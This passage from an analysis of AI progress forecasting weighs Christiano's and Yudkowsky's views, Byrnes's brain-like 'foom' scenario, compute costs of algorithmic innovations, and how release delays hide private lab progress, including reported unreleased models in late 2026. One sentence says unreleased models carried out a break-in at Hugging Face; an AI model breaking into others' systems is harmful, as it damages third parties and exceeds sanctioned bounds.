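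Programming tools give mixed evidence. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double it annually, which implies at most $160 million by 2025. By November 2025, six months after its general release, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion. Revenue grew far faster than he guessed, but weaker products had already earned money before then, as he expected.

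The broad measures of capability also fit Christiano's view fairly well. The clearest jump since their debate came with the arrival of reasoning models and was equivalent to about nine months of progress.

But Yudkowsky's point has also held up: we can't tell from smooth curves which abilities will arrive when. In 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Nobody could have predicted the date of that proof from the capabilities index. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies.

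### A different kind of AI on one graphics chip

Steven Byrnes thinks ordinary language-model progress owes little to new learning methods beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but he expects a much bigger jump from a different kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind for superintelligence and that somebody will eventually find a better kind that works more like the brain.

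His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million similar units running a mostly uniform learning algorithm, one simple enough for its instructions to fit in our genome. The same algorithm can learn farming, physics or how to run a company. He argues that if evolution found such an algorithm, people could too.

Byrnes makes unusually specific guesses about what would follow:

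- Training an AI to human level would take about one gaming graphics chip, or a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.
- Going from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models keep improving, implies millions of person-years for the same gap.
- That last stretch would take between zero and two years on the calendar, and a single training run might cover all of it.

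He doesn't expect the developers to release a product first, or even to use the system much themselves. They wouldn't need income to pay for more chips, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. There would then be no warning from public benchmarks or sales.

Byrnes expects such a short gap because he thinks a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. Language models get much of their ability by imitating people, which makes them useful quickly but, in his view, limits how capable they can become. For a brain-like system, most of the difficulty would come before it was any use at all, and getting from human level to far beyond it would then be easy. Progress would be gradual only if something kept holding the system back after it became impressive, and Byrnes can't see what that would be.

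The brain is good evidence that a very efficient general learner is possible, but much weaker evidence that the last stage of building one would take so little work. Byrnes acknowledges that scientists have spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex without working out how it learns. One critic commenting on his essay expects progress to take six months to a few years even under a new paradigm, because compute will probably remain a key driver. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go in days, but several weaker versions of AlphaGo were already public.

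Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in highly profitable technologies are rare, but argues that something valuable can still go undiscovered. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. AI has now produced a proof. This doesn't refute his point, since the proof went undiscovered for over 150 years, but it makes it more likely that AI would find any simple core of intelligence that people have missed.

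Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful tools, like programming software, and never become independent researchers. The 3-SAT algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis is strong evidence against this view. Anthropic reports that its internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

If new ideas need huge experiments, only a few companies can find them, and each idea takes time to validate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks at 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

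Many algorithmic innovations needed surprisingly little compute to develop. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at 40% of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, could do that in 28 hours. Around half of the innovations used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and around half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter used almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing exactly the same calculations, so testing them didn't require long training runs.

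This seems to support Byrnes, since a small group can afford enough computing to find something important. But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported for ideas that worked. The count leaves out the failures and most of the later runs that showed whether an idea still helped at a larger scale. Those runs matter because small tests can mislead, as some of Khatri and colleagues' short reinforcement-learning runs did.

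The Transformer took far less compute to develop than to turn into a broadly capable system. Training GPT-3 took about 7,500 times as much compute as all the experiments in the original paper, and getting there took three years, with public steps along the way. Byrnes's scenario requires that turning the new idea into a broadly capable system also take little compute. Barnett's data can't test that, because every innovation he studied was an improvement to existing kinds of neural network.

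The compute used in experiments is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that used a significant amount. If this continues, the typical new idea in 2028 will need about 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Most small groups couldn't test an idea at that scale, though large companies could still test many at once. Some of the growth may reflect researchers using the chips they have, so it doesn't prove that good ideas now require more compute.

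Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, expects new ideas to drive progress. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and argued that AI was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He noted that AlexNet had needed only two graphics chips. His company, Safe Superintelligence, started in 2024 with a plan to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, though by the time of the interview he had come to put more value on releasing AI gradually. Serious investors have been willing to fund the company's private work on new ideas, but it is not yet clear whether that work will succeed.

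How soon might a new paradigm come? Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, makes a rough estimate from how long ago the last one arrived. If that was *a* years ago, his rule gives

chance of another within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

One estimate of the chance of another major advance is based on how long ago the last one happened. The Transformer was nine years old at the time of the estimate, so the chance of something equally important within the next three years was 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. The same method, with modern deep learning dated to 2010, gives a 25% chance of an advance that big within about five years.

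This depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes reasoning models, which were only about two years old. By the same rule, another advance of that size had a 25% chance of arriving within eight months.

Alexander also notes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Companies already have the computers, so they could scale up a new method much faster. He still expects progress to continue at about the old rate, because companies will switch only when language models stop improving, and the new method will start from the level those models reached. That seems too confident. If the new method is a scale-dependent innovation, its first large training run could bring years of gains at once. In the earlier example with invented scaling laws, a method that arrived five years late produced a 32-fold jump.

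### What a delay hides

Progress inside a company can look sudden from outside even if it is perfectly steady. The amount of hidden progress is simple to calculate:

hidden progress = delay × rate of progress

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have recently improved by about 14 points a year. If a company waits seven months before releasing each model, its private models will be about 8 points ahead of its public ones.

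This doesn't necessarily put a release above the public trend. If the delay is always seven months, the public sees a smooth trend that is seven months late. A release gets ahead of trend only if the delay shrinks or if private progress has been faster than public progress. Here are four cases, all starting from a public trend of 14 points a year:

| What the company does | Rise over its last public model | Distance above the public trend |
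|---|---|---|
| Releases a model every year, always seven months late | 14 points | 0 |
| Does the same, then releases its next model with no delay | 22 points | 8 points |
| Stays silent for a year at the usual pace, then releases with no delay | 14 points | 0 |
| Stays silent for a year at twice the usual pace, then releases with no delay | 28 points | 14 points |

(In the last two cases, the company had no delay before it went silent.)

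The third case would still feel sudden to anyone who judged AI by the latest product. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later. People who had kept extending the trend through the silent year would not be surprised by the third case, but the fourth would be a full year of progress ahead of what they expected.

DeepMind kept AlphaGo secret for a short but important period. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, less than four months later. By Silver's account, AlphaGo gained three stones between the Fan Hui match and the match against Lee Sedol five months later. If it improved steadily, it was already about two stones stronger than the published version when DeepMind announced the result. At the old pace of about one stone a year, the delay would have hidden only a third of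 a stone, a small part of AlphaGo's lead. Estimating how much progress a delay hides therefore requires the developer's private rate of improvement, which outsiders usually don't know.

The delay was longer for GPT-4, at about seven months. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after further work and safety testing. In between, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, so millions of people first used modern AI through a system that was already well behind the best one in existence.

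That delay may have made the public record smoother. GPT-4's 7-point gain over GPT-3.5 looked ordinary because it came a year later. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 in August 2022 with the same abilities, the 7 points would have arrived in about five months and looked like a jump. GPT-4 improved somewhat during the wait, so this overstates the effect. Still, smooth progress across public releases is weak evidence of smooth progress inside companies.

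### The unreleased models of late 2026

In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they had released. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should use future models only internally, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

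Some public evidence supports the sources' account of how powerful these models are. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These results show that the models are strong in mathematics and computer security, but not how far ahead they are in general or how much of their success came from letting them work for longer than customers could afford.

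Neither company has given completion dates or broad test scores for these models, so we can't calculate the hidden progress. At the recent public pace, a six-month delay would hide 7 points. If the pace inside a company has doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the same delay would hide 14.

The gap could soon grow. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If a company stops releasing its best models but keeps training new ones, the gap grows by a year's progress every year. It could grow faster if the private models speed up the company's research. Some insiders favour giving outsiders specialised products for science or business, but never the full model. Those products might reveal progress in a few areas but little about the model's general ability.

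### How long an idea stays private

A private lead also shrinks when competitors find the same idea. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full chains of thought, partly to protect its advantage. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model that scored similarly to OpenAI's preview on some mathematics tests, and Alibaba followed a week later. Google released a reasoning model in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a description of its training. R1 roughly matched the full version of o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a similar model the same day.

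A competitor matched o1 and published its method about four months after the preview. That is too short a time for all of these groups to have started from nothing, and some were probably already working on similar methods, since the main ingredients had been public for years. The preview still helped them by proving that the approach worked. OpenAI had reportedly started work in 2023, so the four months cover only how long its lead lasted after the preview.

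GPT-4's lead lasted much longer, about a year from its release. OpenAI's lead over its competitors' public models lasted about 19 months if counted from the end of GPT-4's training, and more than a third of that time passed before the release. GPT-4 was expensive to train, and a competitor needed enough chips as well as the right methods. GPT-4's lead is probably the best recent evidence that one company can stay well ahead for over a year.

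Typical gaps have been smaller. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Both estimates compare released models, so they leave out any extra lead companies have in unreleased work.

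The mathematical results of late 2026 provide rare evidence of that private lead. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on Monday, 26 October, that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. (Anthropic's paper is dated 27 October but went online on Monday evening, California time.) Anthropic dates its discovery to 16 October and describes OpenAI's work as independent. If that date is right, Anthropic had the core result ten days before either announcement and couldn't have copied it from OpenAI's paper.

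It happened again on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases on his blog.

The announcements may make the discoveries look closer together than they were. A company that already has a result has good reason to publish it quickly once a competitor announces one. Both companies were also likely to try the same famous problems. The results show what the models could do but not how the companies trained them, so they don't rule out a secret training method at either company.

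Still, if one company's private models had been years ahead in mathematics, its competitor probably wouldn't have had the same proofs ready within days, twice in a month. The two companies seem to have been fairly close, at least in mathematics. But both sets of results came from unreleased models, so they don't show how far ahead of everyone else the two companies were.
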